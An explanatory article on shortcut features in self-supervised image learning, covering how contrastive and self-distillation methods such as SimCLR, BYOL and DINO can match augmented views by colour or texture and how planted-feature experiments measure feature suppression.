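# Shortcut features in data augmentation: when self-supervised image models group by colour and texture instead of class

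## What are self-supervised learning, augmentation and shortcut features?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers come from the data. In computer vision, the trained network usually turns each image into a *representation*, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A classifier that uses these vectors instead of raw pixels needs far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch. The approach therefore suits fields with many images but few labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) name histopathology, remote sensing and astronomy in *DINOv3*. They trained their own model largely on 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts.

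Many self-supervised methods train a network to give similar representations to two randomly altered copies of the same image. Each alteration, such as cropping, recolouring or blurring, is an *augmentation*, and each altered copy is a *view*. Researchers choose augmentations that keep the subject recognisable while changing incidental detail. They hope the network will match views by their subject, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee this. If the augmentations leave colour or texture intact, the network may be able to match views by those alone, and it can then give a brown dog and a brown sofa similar representations. Colour is then a *shortcut feature*, which is a feature that solves the training task but doesn't help with the task the representation is meant for.

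### One photograph through a contrastive training step

In contrastive learning, the network has to pick out, from many views, the one that comes from the same image as a given view. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a widely used recipe developed at Google. For example, a batch (the group of images that the network processes together) might hold only two photographs, one of a brown dog on a lawn and one of a red car.

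The program makes two views of each photograph. For each view, it cuts out a random region, resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. One view of the dog may show the head in a bluish tint, and the other the hind legs and a lot of grass. These two views form a *positive pair*. For the first dog view, the two car views are *negatives*, which training pushes away. SimCLR uses all the other views in the batch as negatives instead of searching for them, so in a batch of N photographs each view has one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives. In the paper's largest batch, 8,192 photographs, each view has 16,382 negatives.

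The *encoder*, by default a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation *h* of 2,048 numbers. A *projection head*, a small network with one hidden layer, maps *h* to a vector *z* of 128 numbers. The program compares the *z* vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

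The InfoNCE loss turns these similarities into a single number. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For one view and K negatives, the version with cosine similarity, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also takes as its starting point, is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(s(z, z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s(z, z_k^{-})/\tau)}$$

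Here $z$ is the vector of the anchor (the view being compared), $z^{+}$ is the vector of its positive, and $z_1^{-}$ to $z_K^{-}$ are the vectors of the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that the researcher sets, and lowering it makes small differences in similarity count more. The fraction acts as the probability of choosing the positive from K + 1 options, so the loss is the cross-entropy of that choice.

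Suppose the first dog view has a similarity of 0.8 with the second dog view and of 0.3 and 0.1 with the two car views, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The exponentials are exp(1.6) = 4.95, exp(0.6) = 1.82 and exp(0.2) = 1.22. The fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.82 + 1.22) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.48. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. At $\tau$ = 0.1, the best of the temperatures that Chen and colleagues compared, the original similarities give a loss of 0.008, and this comparison barely changes the network's weights. Training repeats the computation with every view as the anchor, averages the losses and adjusts the encoder and head to lower the average.

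The formula uses only similarities, with no term for what the images show. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible score for a candidate is proportional to its probability of being this anchor's partner divided by its probability of being a random draw. Any property that two views of an image share and most other images lack will raise that ratio, whether it is the dog's anatomy or the green of the lawn. Training also selects negatives without regard to class. If the second photograph had shown another dog, training would still have pushed its views away from those of the first, as Chen and Hinton (2020) make clear in *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*.

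After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep *h*. A linear classifier did more than ten percentage points better on *h* than on *z*. They conjecture that the head removes information that the augmentations alter, such as colour or orientation, which lets *h* keep it. To test this, they added rotation to the augmentations and trained a small network to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a view. It was right 67.6 per cent of the time from *h* and 25.6 per cent from *z*, where guessing gives 25 per cent, so a representation can hold information that the loss doesn't require.

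### Training without negatives, and masked prediction

Self-distillation methods match views without using negatives. In BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, 2020), an online network receives one view and uses a small extra network, called the predictor, to predict a target network's output for the other view. Training updates only the online network directly; the target's weights are a slow moving average of the online weights. The networks could collapse, giving every image the same vector and so making the predictions perfect. The loss does not rule this out, but in practice the combination of the predictor and the averaged target prevented it. BYOL reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing either the predictor or the target network reduced accuracy to 0.3 per cent or less,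 although a faster-learning predictor could make up for a missing target network.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network. The teacher is again a moving average of the student, and both networks convert their output into a probability distribution. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no single dimension dominates, and sharpening keeps the distribution from becoming flat.

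Masked prediction needs only one view of an image, part of which the model predicts from the rest. The masked autoencoder in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75 per cent of an image's patches and predicts their pixel values; the loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches. This method depends much less on augmentation than view matching does. A linear classifier on its representations reached 73.5 per cent on ImageNet with random cropping and 65.7 per cent with no augmentation, and colour changes made the result slightly worse. Other methods predict the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels. According to the survey of earlier work in *VINO* (2026), I-JEPA and CAPI rely on masked prediction alone, while iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine it with self-distillation. DINOv3, whose largest model has 6.7 billion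 parameters, therefore still trains partly by view matching.

### Which test shows what a representation groups together?

*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists three common ways to test a representation: nearest-neighbour evaluation, linear evaluation and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the other two tests show more about what it learned during self-supervised training. In *linear evaluation*, researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its output using labelled images, and report the classifier's accuracy on new images. In *nearest-neighbour evaluation*, they store the representations of labelled images and classify each new image by a vote among those closest to its own representation. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best for most of their models. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*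 (2026) measures closeness by cosine similarity and reports the better of the results for 10 and 20 neighbours.

A representation can contain the class and still group images by colour, because a linear classifier can learn to ignore some directions in the representation, while distance depends on all of them. For example, a representation might have two coordinates, the first for colour (5 for red, −5 for blue) and the second for class (1 for bird, −1 for car). A linear classifier that uses only the second coordinate makes no mistakes. But a red bird at (5, 1) is at distance 2 from a red car and 10 from a blue bird, so if the labelled set has no other red bird, its nearest neighbour is a car.

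Linear and nearest-neighbour evaluation can give different results for the same model. Caron and colleagues report 69.1 per cent linear and 60.7 per cent nearest-neighbour accuracy for SimCLR on ImageNet, while a supervised network of the same design scored 79.3 on both. The two tests can also rank methods differently. In the same comparison, two other self-supervised methods changed places, with OBoW beating Barlow Twins by 73.8 to 73.2 under linear evaluation but losing by 61.9 to 66.0 on nearest neighbours. *Learning by Sorting* (2023) uses the nearest-neighbour score to measure how often neighbouring points share a class, and the linear score to measure whether a flat boundary can separate the classes.

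The nearest-neighbour test also requires choices. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, calls it the more direct evaluation, but uses a validation set to select the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the vector to compare. The test counts only right and wrong labels, so you have to look at the wrong neighbours or measure their colours to learn that they share a colour.

### Two meanings of pixel-level similarity

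When people call two images similar at the pixel level, they may mean that the average squared difference between pixels at the same position is small. The masked autoencoder's loss is a distance of this kind. They may also mean that the images have similar *low-level statistics*, which are properties a program can compute without recognising anything, such as local texture or a colour histogram (a count of how many pixels have each colour).

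Two images can differ at every pixel and still have identical histograms. For example, shifting a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 by one place gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean squared difference between the rows is 1, the largest possible, but each row has two black pixels and two white ones. Similarly, if one crop of a photograph shows a dog's head and another shows its hind legs, the crops differ greatly pixel by pixel but share the fur, the lawn and the light. Random cropping destroys pixel alignment, but a network can still match views easily by their low-level statistics.

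*Semantic similarity* is agreement in what two images show, usually measured by whether they share a class label. It differs from both kinds of closeness. For example, a small bird and a small aeroplane against the same grey sky belong to different classes, but if each fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, more than 99 per cent of the pixels can be identical.

### When does a feature count as a shortcut?

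Whether a feature that solves the training task is a shortcut depends on the later task. The green of the lawn is misleading for telling dog breeds apart but useful for sorting photographs by land cover. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of watermarks. A network that learns to predict how far an image has been rotated can use the watermark's lettering, which doesn't help with object recognition but would be ideal for detecting watermarks. Because the later task is often unknown during training, the paper instead defines shortcuts by the training task alone, as easily learned features that let the network stop learning once it has found them. This definition includes a dog's eyes, which are an easy clue to which way is up, even though they also help to recognise dogs.

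Shortcuts can severely damage the learned representation. Minderer and colleagues added a small arrow to the corner of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that the arrow revealed the rotation. A linear classifier on the resulting representation reached 17.8 per cent accuracy, against 81.8 per cent after training on clean images. Their main proposal is a trained "lens" that removes such cues.

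Researchers had encountered shortcuts before contrastive learning became popular. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one image patch occupied relative to another. They expected it to exploit lines and textures that continue from patch to patch, so they left a gap of about half a patch between patches and randomly shifted each one by up to 7 pixels. The network still used chromatic aberration, the faint colour fringes that appear because camera lenses focus different wavelengths differently. In some cameras, for example, the green channel is slightly shrunk towards the centre of the image. These fringes reveal where on the lens each patch was, and the locations of two patches give their relative position.

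This became apparent in a nearest-neighbour search, where some patches retrieved others from the same place in the frame, whatever they showed. A separate network, trained to predict a patch's coordinates, had an error of 0.255 on the tenth of images where it did best, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Suppressing the green–magenta contrast raised the error to 0.321. The cue was strong in only some photographs, and the correction weakened it but did not clearly remove it.

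Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut an image into nine tiles, shuffled them and trained a network to identify how they had been shuffled. They left gaps between the tiles to keep the network from matching continuous edges, gave every tile the same mean and spread of brightness, and shifted the colour channels by small random amounts to keep it from using chromatic aberration. They then removed one of these precautions at a time and measured how well the network solved puzzles and how well its features worked for object detection.

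| Precaution left out | Puzzles solved (%) | Object detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 52.6 |
| Colour-channel shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| Equal brightness statistics | 90 | 43.5 |
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |

Every omission made the network better at puzzles and worse at detection, but a larger gain on the puzzles did not reliably mean a larger loss on detection. Brightness statistics raised the puzzle score by only two points but lowered the detection score by nine. That was a larger drop than edge continuity caused, even though edge continuity was almost enough to solve the puzzles. A high score on the training task is therefore not evidence that the representation is useful.

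Doersch and colleagues also considered a simpler task, in which the network would detect whether a patch of an image had been replaced by one from a different image. They rejected it as trivial because differences in colour statistics and lighting would be enough to solve it, and compared patches within a single image instead. Contrastive learning returned to comparing across images, with the positive taken from the same photograph as the anchor and the negatives from other photographs.

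## What happens when the two training views share their colours?

Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, while crops of different photographs often don't. A contrastive network could therefore match many crops of the same photograph by colour. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with one or two augmentations at a time. A linear classifier on the resulting representations reached 33.1 per cent accuracy with cropping alone, 18.8 per cent with colour distortion alone and 56.3 per cent with both.

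### The SimCLR augmentation experiment

The experiment used a ResNet-50 encoder and compared cropping, rotation, cutout (blanking out part of the image), colour distortion, blur and Sobel filtering, which keeps mainly edges. ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, so SimCLR always crops and resizes them, which makes it hard to study the other alterations separately. Chen and colleagues therefore took one random crop of each photograph, used it unchanged as one view, and applied the alteration being tested to the same crop to make the other view.

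With colour distortion alone, both views showed exactly the same region, one of them recoloured, so the network could match them by the position of their edges. With cropping alone, one view was an enlarged part of the other in its original colours, so the network could match them by colour. Using both alterations made both cues unreliable.

No single alteration gave a good representation, even though the networks identified the positives almost perfectly. Combining two alterations made matching harder but the representation much better. Matching accuracy was also a poor guide to representation quality in other SimCLR experiments. In a comparison of loss settings, one network found the positive among 4,096 examples 92.1 per cent of the time and scored 57.0 per cent under linear evaluation, while another found it 87.8 per cent of the time and scored 64.4 per cent. Harder matching didn't always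 help, though, as a third network found the positive only 59.1 per cent of the time and scored 58.0 per cent.

Altering only one view lowers accuracy. With the full recipe applied to both views, SimCLR reached 64.5 per cent after 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The one-view results are therefore better for comparing augmentations than for estimating the accuracy of ordinary training. Accuracy was 33.1 per cent with cropping alone, 18.8 per cent with colour distortion alone and 56.3 per cent with both, so adding colour distortion to cropping gained 23.2 percentage points, and adding cropping to colour distortion gained 37.5.

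### Stronger colour changes, with and without labels

SimCLR's colour distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of 80 per cent of views, and it turns 20 per cent of views grey. A strength setting scales the random changes. At strength 1, the distortion multiplies contrast by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8 and shifts hue by up to a fifth of the colour circle in either direction. At strength 1/8, the factor is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the largest hue shift is a fortieth of the circle. Chen and colleagues used the same augmentations, at four strengths, to train both SimCLR and supervised networks, which learn from class labels.

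| Colour distortion | SimCLR, linear evaluation (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR and slightly hurt the supervised networks. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found using supervised learning, gave the best supervised accuracy, 77.1 per cent, but only 61.1 per cent for SimCLR.

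SimCLR gained only 3.6 points between the weakest and strongest colour changes, compared with 23.2 points from adding colour distortion to plain crops. One likely reason is that even the weakest setting turns a fifth of views grey. This happens independently for each view, so about 32 per cent of positive pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) combine a grey view with a coloured one. Colour was therefore not a fully reliable cue at any setting in this comparison.

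Labels change which features lower the loss. A supervised network has to give a red car and a blue car the same label, so recognising the colours of individual photographs doesn't help it much. SimCLR has to tell the two cars apart, and their colours help. Without labels, only the augmentations can make colour unreliable. Colour distortion can also remove information that a supervised network would use, such as the yellow of a lemon.

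However, the decline in supervised accuracy was partly due to short training. The networks in the table trained for 90 epochs. In separate runs of 500 epochs, supervised accuracy was 76.2 per cent with crops alone, 76.5 with colour distortion added and 76.7 with blur as well. Strong colour distortion has little effect on a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy once the network has trained for long enough.

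### Do colour histograms explain the gain?

Chen and colleagues suggested that a network trained only on crops matches them by their colour distribution. They illustrated this with histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs, pooling the red, green and blue values. Without colour distortion, crops of the same photograph had similar histograms that differed from the other photograph's. Colour distortion removed the similarity between crops of the same photograph.

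The paper offers this explanation as a conjecture. The histograms show that a usable cue exists in two photographs, and the accuracy figures show that recolouring one view improves the representation, but neither shows what the trained network used to match its crops. Finding out requires measuring the colour information in the representation or planting a known feature in the images, as later experiments did. The comparison also does not show how colour distortion helps, because the distortion both makes the colours of a positive pair differ and gives the network more varied images to learn from.

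*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains the same results differently. It treats colour distortion as a random change in brightness and analyses how close augmentation can bring two different images of the same class. If a crop contains only one kind of object, adding colour distortion halves the smallest distance between the two images. The effect is weaker when the view contains several kinds of content, as an uncropped photograph often does. The paper suggests that this partly explains the 18.8 per cent for colour distortion alone. On this account, colour distortion helps by making images of the same class overlap, and could help even if the network had never relied on colour as a shortcut.

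### How much of the matching could colour do?

A rough calculation shows why the shortcut is plausible. A batch of 4,096 photographs gives 8,192 views, so each view has 8,191 candidates for its partner. If all are equally likely at first, identifying the right one takes log₂ 8,191, or about 13 bits of information, equivalent to 13 yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of candidates.

Suppose the network records only the average red, green and blue of a view, each rounded to one of eight levels. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, or 9 bits. If photographs were spread evenly over the combinations and cropping never changed them, about 16 of the 8,190 negatives would share the positive's combination. The network would then have about 17 candidates left, and choosing among them takes 4.1 bits. The lowest InfoNCE loss it could reach with this description would be log 17, or 2.83,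 compared with log 8,191, or 9.01, for blind guessing. Also recording how much each colour channel varies within the view, again in eight levels, would bring the nominal total to 18 bits, more than the 13 needed to pick out one of 8,191 candidates.

Real photographs supply less information than these nominal figures. A bright photograph tends to have high values in all three channels, so the averages partly repeat one another. Many photographs also have similar overall colours and fall into a few combinations. Two crops of the same photograph can also differ in colour, for example when one shows mostly dog and the other mostly lawn. The relevant quantity is the *mutual information* between the two descriptions, which is how much one view's description reduces uncertainty about the other's.

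For example, suppose the crowding reduces the 9 bits to 6, and one view's combination narrows the other's to four equally likely possibilities. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so colour supplies 6 − 2 = 4 bits. Four bits would cut the 8,191 candidates to about 512, which helps but is far from enough to find the positive. A network can also use finer colour detail, texture and lighting, so it could still solve the task with low-level statistics even though three rounded averages supply so little information. Independent colour distortion reduces the mutual information directly, because each view's colours become a worse guide to the other's.

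### Training without negatives

BYOL isn't trained to distinguish an image from negatives, so it may rely less on colour. Grill and colleagues tested this by removing augmentations from BYOL and from their own reproduction of SimCLR. They trained each ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on ImageNet and averaged the linear evaluation results over three runs.

| Augmentations | BYOL (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
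| Full set | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| No colour distortion | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Random crops only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

Removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 points and BYOL's by 9.1. In both methods, this was most of the drop from using crops alone. SimCLR's crop-only accuracy is higher here than the 33.1 per cent in the original experiment, but the set-ups differ because the original runs altered only one view.

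Grill and colleagues accept the histogram explanation for SimCLR. If colour is enough to separate the images in a batch, the contrastive loss does little to make the network represent anything else. BYOL instead trains its online network to predict the target network's whole output. If that output reflects shape as well as colour, representing both improves the online network's predictions.

Another experiment in the BYOL paper shows that a network can learn something useful by predicting an arbitrary target. A network with random weights reached only 1.4 per cent accuracy under linear evaluation, but a second network trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8 per cent. This makes the paper's explanation more credible but doesn't test it directly, because BYOL also differs from SimCLR in using a predictor and a target network. BYOL still lost 9.1 points without colour distortion, so dropping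 negatives doesn't make a method independent of it.

The effect also varies with the dataset and with any extra task the network is given. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022), removing random colour changes lowered BYOL's score on the small images of CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points. When the network also had to predict how far an image had been rotated, the drop was 0.61 points. Rotating an image by 90 degrees doesn't change its colour histogram, so the network can't use the histogram to predict the rotation.

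### Tests on vision transformers

Most large image models now use vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, instead of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet with the DINO loss. When trained on two different large crops of each photograph, with random colour changes and blur, the model reached 72.6 per cent accuracy under linear evaluation and 72.4 per cent under nearest-neighbour evaluation. When it was trained instead on four versions of the same crop that differed only in colour, blur and similar properties, linear accuracy fell to 38.5 per cent and nearest-neighbour accuracy to 22.4 per cent.

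This agrees with SimCLR's poor result for colour distortion alone. The larger fall in nearest-neighbour accuracy suggests that the representation kept some class information but no longer placed images of the same class close together. Sunagad and colleagues didn't test the reverse, different crops without colour changes, because they considered colour changes necessary for training at this scale.

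In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing independent colour changes and similar alterations to each view. Their method, JEM, trains a student network to match a teacher's output for each patch that appears in both views. They trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet-22k, a bigger collection than the standard ImageNet benchmark, and tested its frozen representations with a small trained classifier. Removing the alterations lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.8 to 74.8 per cent and the ADE20k score from 48.1 to 31.4. ADE20k involves labelling every pixel of a scene, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Other changes to the views, such as removing small crops or masking, lowered the scores by at most 1.6 points on ImageNet and 2.8 on ADE20k.

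Seitzer and colleagues believe that the colour changes stop the model from using pixel-level details as a shortcut. JEM is especially vulnerable to this shortcut because it places both crops on the same patch grid. Unless each crop's colours are changed separately, a patch that appears in both can have identical pixels in each, so the network could match it without using anything as general as a colour histogram.

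The strongest evidence against the shortcut explanation comes from Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024). In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, they trained DINOv2 on different crops of each photograph but applied exactly the same colour changes and blur to every crop. The changes still differed between photographs. For example, every view of a dog photograph might have a blue tint and every view of a car photograph a yellow one. The training images therefore varied widely in colour, but colour was still a good clue to which views belonged together.

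When both views received the same colour changes instead of independent ones, DINOv2's linear accuracy fell by only 1.3 points with standard ImageNet as the training set, 1.0 with ImageNet-22k and 0.4 with a collection of 142 million images. The drop should have been much larger if DINOv2 learned mainly from colour differences between views. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to the training data. Consistent with this, removing the colour changes altogether lowered performance much more than sharing them did on standard ImageNet, though with enough data even crop-only training performed almost as well as training with all the augmentations.

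DINOv2 also learns by masked prediction, which might protect it from the shortcut. When Moutakanni and colleagues removed this objective in training on the largest collection, the drop in performance from sharing colour changes grew from 0.4 to 1.4 points, which is still small. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that every view-matching method needs its views to differ in colour. It is weaker evidence about SimCLR, whose loss directly rewards any feature that separates one photograph from the others. It also doesn't contradict the JEM result, because DINOv2 compares whole crops at different scales and so usually can't match them pixel by pixel.

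The same study shows that the damage from removing colour changes depends on the other training settings. With settings tuned for long training on large datasets, DINOv2 trained on standard ImageNet with only cropping and resizing reached 49.6 per cent. Settings tuned for short training on ImageNet raised this to 78.7 per cent, and changing the learning rate alone raised it to 74.2 per cent. Grill and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they removed augmentations, so some of the losses they measured for BYOL and SimCLR may come from settings that didn't suit plain crops.

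## Why does a model learn the easier feature and neglect the rest?

A network that matches two crops of a dog photograph by colour may not represent the dog's shape. This is *feature suppression*, in which a network fails to represent one useful feature because another already solves the training task. It is hard to study with ordinary photographs because researchers can't easily change how much colour helps with matching while keeping everything else the same. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) instead added a second feature to existing images and controlled how useful it was.

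### Experiments with planted features

Their first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, lays handwritten MNIST digits over ImageNet photographs. Each photograph gets one digit image, copied to nine fixed positions, before the program makes the two views. Both views are then likely to contain the digit, and recolouring doesn't change its shape. The researchers varied the number of different digit images, up to 60,000. The digit doesn't help to match views if every photograph carries the same digit image, but with 1,024 different images, recognising the digit rules out all but about a thousandth of the negatives, which provides 10 bits of information.

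After training SimCLR on these pictures, Chen, Luo and Li trained one linear classifier to recognise the digits and another to recognise the ImageNet classes. As the number of different digits grew, accuracy on digits rose and accuracy on ImageNet classes fell steeply. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. The number of different digits had little effect on a ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels, so the digits hadn't made the objects unrecognisable.

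The second dataset, MultiDigits, places two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One is always 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranges from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using random cropping and resizing. They then tested linear classifiers on canvases that held only one digit. The table gives SimCLR's accuracy at two temperatures and that of a supervised network on the small digit.

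| Size of second digit | Small digit, τ = 0.05 (%) | Second digit, τ = 0.05 (%) | Small digit, τ = 0.2 (%) | Second digit, τ = 0.2 (%) | Small digit, supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 40 × 40 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 × 50 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| 60 × 60 | 88.5 | 98.2 | 24.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 70 × 70 | 74.5 | 97.7 | 19.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
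| 80 × 80 | 39.9 | 98.2 | 20.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scored about 16.5 per cent on the small digit, so SimCLR at the higher temperature learned very little about it once the other digit reached 60 by 60 pixels. The supervised network recognised the small digit at every setting, so the other digit wasn't simply covering it up.

SimCLR can learn about several objects at once when they are the same size. In a related experiment with 28 by 28 pixel digits in random positions, accuracy was 98.9 per cent with either one or eight digits per training image, and 96.4 per cent with sixteen. The small digit dropped out of the representation only when the network could match the views more easily by using a much larger one.

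The third dataset, RandBit, allows more precise control. Chen, Luo and Li added channels to each image alongside the red, green and blue ones. Together, the added channels encode a random binary number, with one bit per channel and the same value at every pixel. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. Linear accuracy fell quickly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the researchers added bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely.

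Fifteen bits are enough because they allow 32,768 different numbers, far more than there are images in a batch. In a batch of 1,024, the expected number of other images that share a given image's number is 1,023 / 32,768, or about 0.03. About 97 per cent of images have a number to themselves, so the network can find their partners without using the picture. Each added bit halves the expected number of matches, and the batch would have to double in size to restore it. Chen, Luo and Li found a similar exponential relation in a separate experiment, and estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

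The damage persisted with several contrastive losses, a range of batch sizes and the memory mechanism of MoCo, which stores negatives from earlier batches. A lower temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy on images without added bits. In preliminary tests, the bits also harmed BYOL, which doesn't use negatives. They had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. One likely reason is that the random number doesn't help to reconstruct the picture, so the autoencoder still has to encode the picture itself.

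*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero when every CIFAR-10 image had its own watermark in the top-left corner, and fell much more slowly without the watermarks. Once the model had used this shortcut, representing the rest of the image could do little to reduce the loss further.

Random bits and watermarks are extreme shortcuts, because they identify almost every image and remain recognisable after augmentation. Colour in a photograph is less reliable at identifying the image and less likely to stay recognisable. The experiments show that suppression can be almost total, but they don't measure how much occurs with ordinary photographs, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets aren't fully realistic. They also found that SimCLR had learned a good deal about objects from ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they clustered regions of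 a picture by the network's internal features, the clusters tended to follow parts of a dog's face, while clusters based on raw pixel colours didn't.

### Why can the loss be at its minimum when a feature is missing?

A network trained on RandBit could represent both the number and the picture. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, explain why InfoNCE doesn't require it to represent both. They say an encoder *suppresses* a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and *distinguishes* a feature if the outputs for different values always fall in separate regions of the output space.

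For example, each picture in a dataset might show a single arrow, with any hue and any direction, chosen independently. An encoder that outputs only the hue distinguishes hue. It suppresses direction, because arrows pointing north produce the same distribution of outputs as arrows pointing south.

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns InfoNCE with an unlimited number of negatives. Apart from constants, the loss is then

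$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{+})\rVert^{2} + \mathbb{E}_{x^{+}} \log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x^{+})^{\top} f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, which outputs vectors of length 1. The views $x$ and $x^{+}$ come from the same image, $x^{-}$ is a view of a random image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term, alignment, is lowest when both views of each image get the same vector. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the vectors of different images spread evenly over the sphere of possible outputs, which is a circle if the encoder outputs two numbers.

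Suppose the augmentations change neither the hue nor the direction of the arrows. One encoder places each picture on the circle according to its hue, and another according to the direction of its arrows. Both encoders map the two views of a picture to the same point and spread the pictures evenly around the circle, so both reach the minimum loss, although each suppresses the feature that the other represents. Proposition 1 extends this to any number of independent features, provided that each feature is evenly spread over a sphere of the same dimension as the output and that augmentation never makes two different images identical.

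Feature suppression can happen even when training minimises the loss perfectly. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes this to the loss's uniformity term, because different features can each minimise it.

Proposition 1 shows that an encoder can suppress a feature and still be optimal, but it requires a single feature to fill the whole output space. If there were only ten colours, an encoder that used only colour could place images at only ten points, and adding shape would lower the loss. The proposition therefore doesn't show that colour alone is enough to reach the minimum with real photographs.

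In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, a study of blood-cell images, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define feature suppression much more broadly. They choose a set of target features in advance, and say that a representation suppresses features if at least one of these can't be recovered exactly by any linear function of the representation. By this standard, almost every real representation suppresses something. Robinson and colleagues count a feature as suppressed only if it leaves the distribution of outputs completely unchanged. Most experiments deal with cases between these extremes and measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls.

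### How do temperature and hard negatives change which feature wins?

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a lower loss goes with a better representation. They used Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images, with 100 for each combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained SimCLR on it without colour jitter or greyscale conversion, so colour remained a reliable cue. They also made STL-digits by placing nine copies of an MNIST digit on each photograph from STL10, which has ten object classes.

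The researchers trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with different settings, and tested each encoder with linear classifiers. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss were better at recognising colours and digits but worse at recognising shapes, textures and the objects in the photographs.

The way the losses were compared may account for part of this pattern. Every loss was calculated at a temperature of 0.5 to put all the encoders on the same scale. This gave the encoders trained at 0.5 an advantage over those trained at lower temperatures, because only the former were trained to minimise that exact loss. They were also among the encoders with the easier matching task. The correlations therefore don't show that a single encoder gets worse at shapes as its own loss falls.

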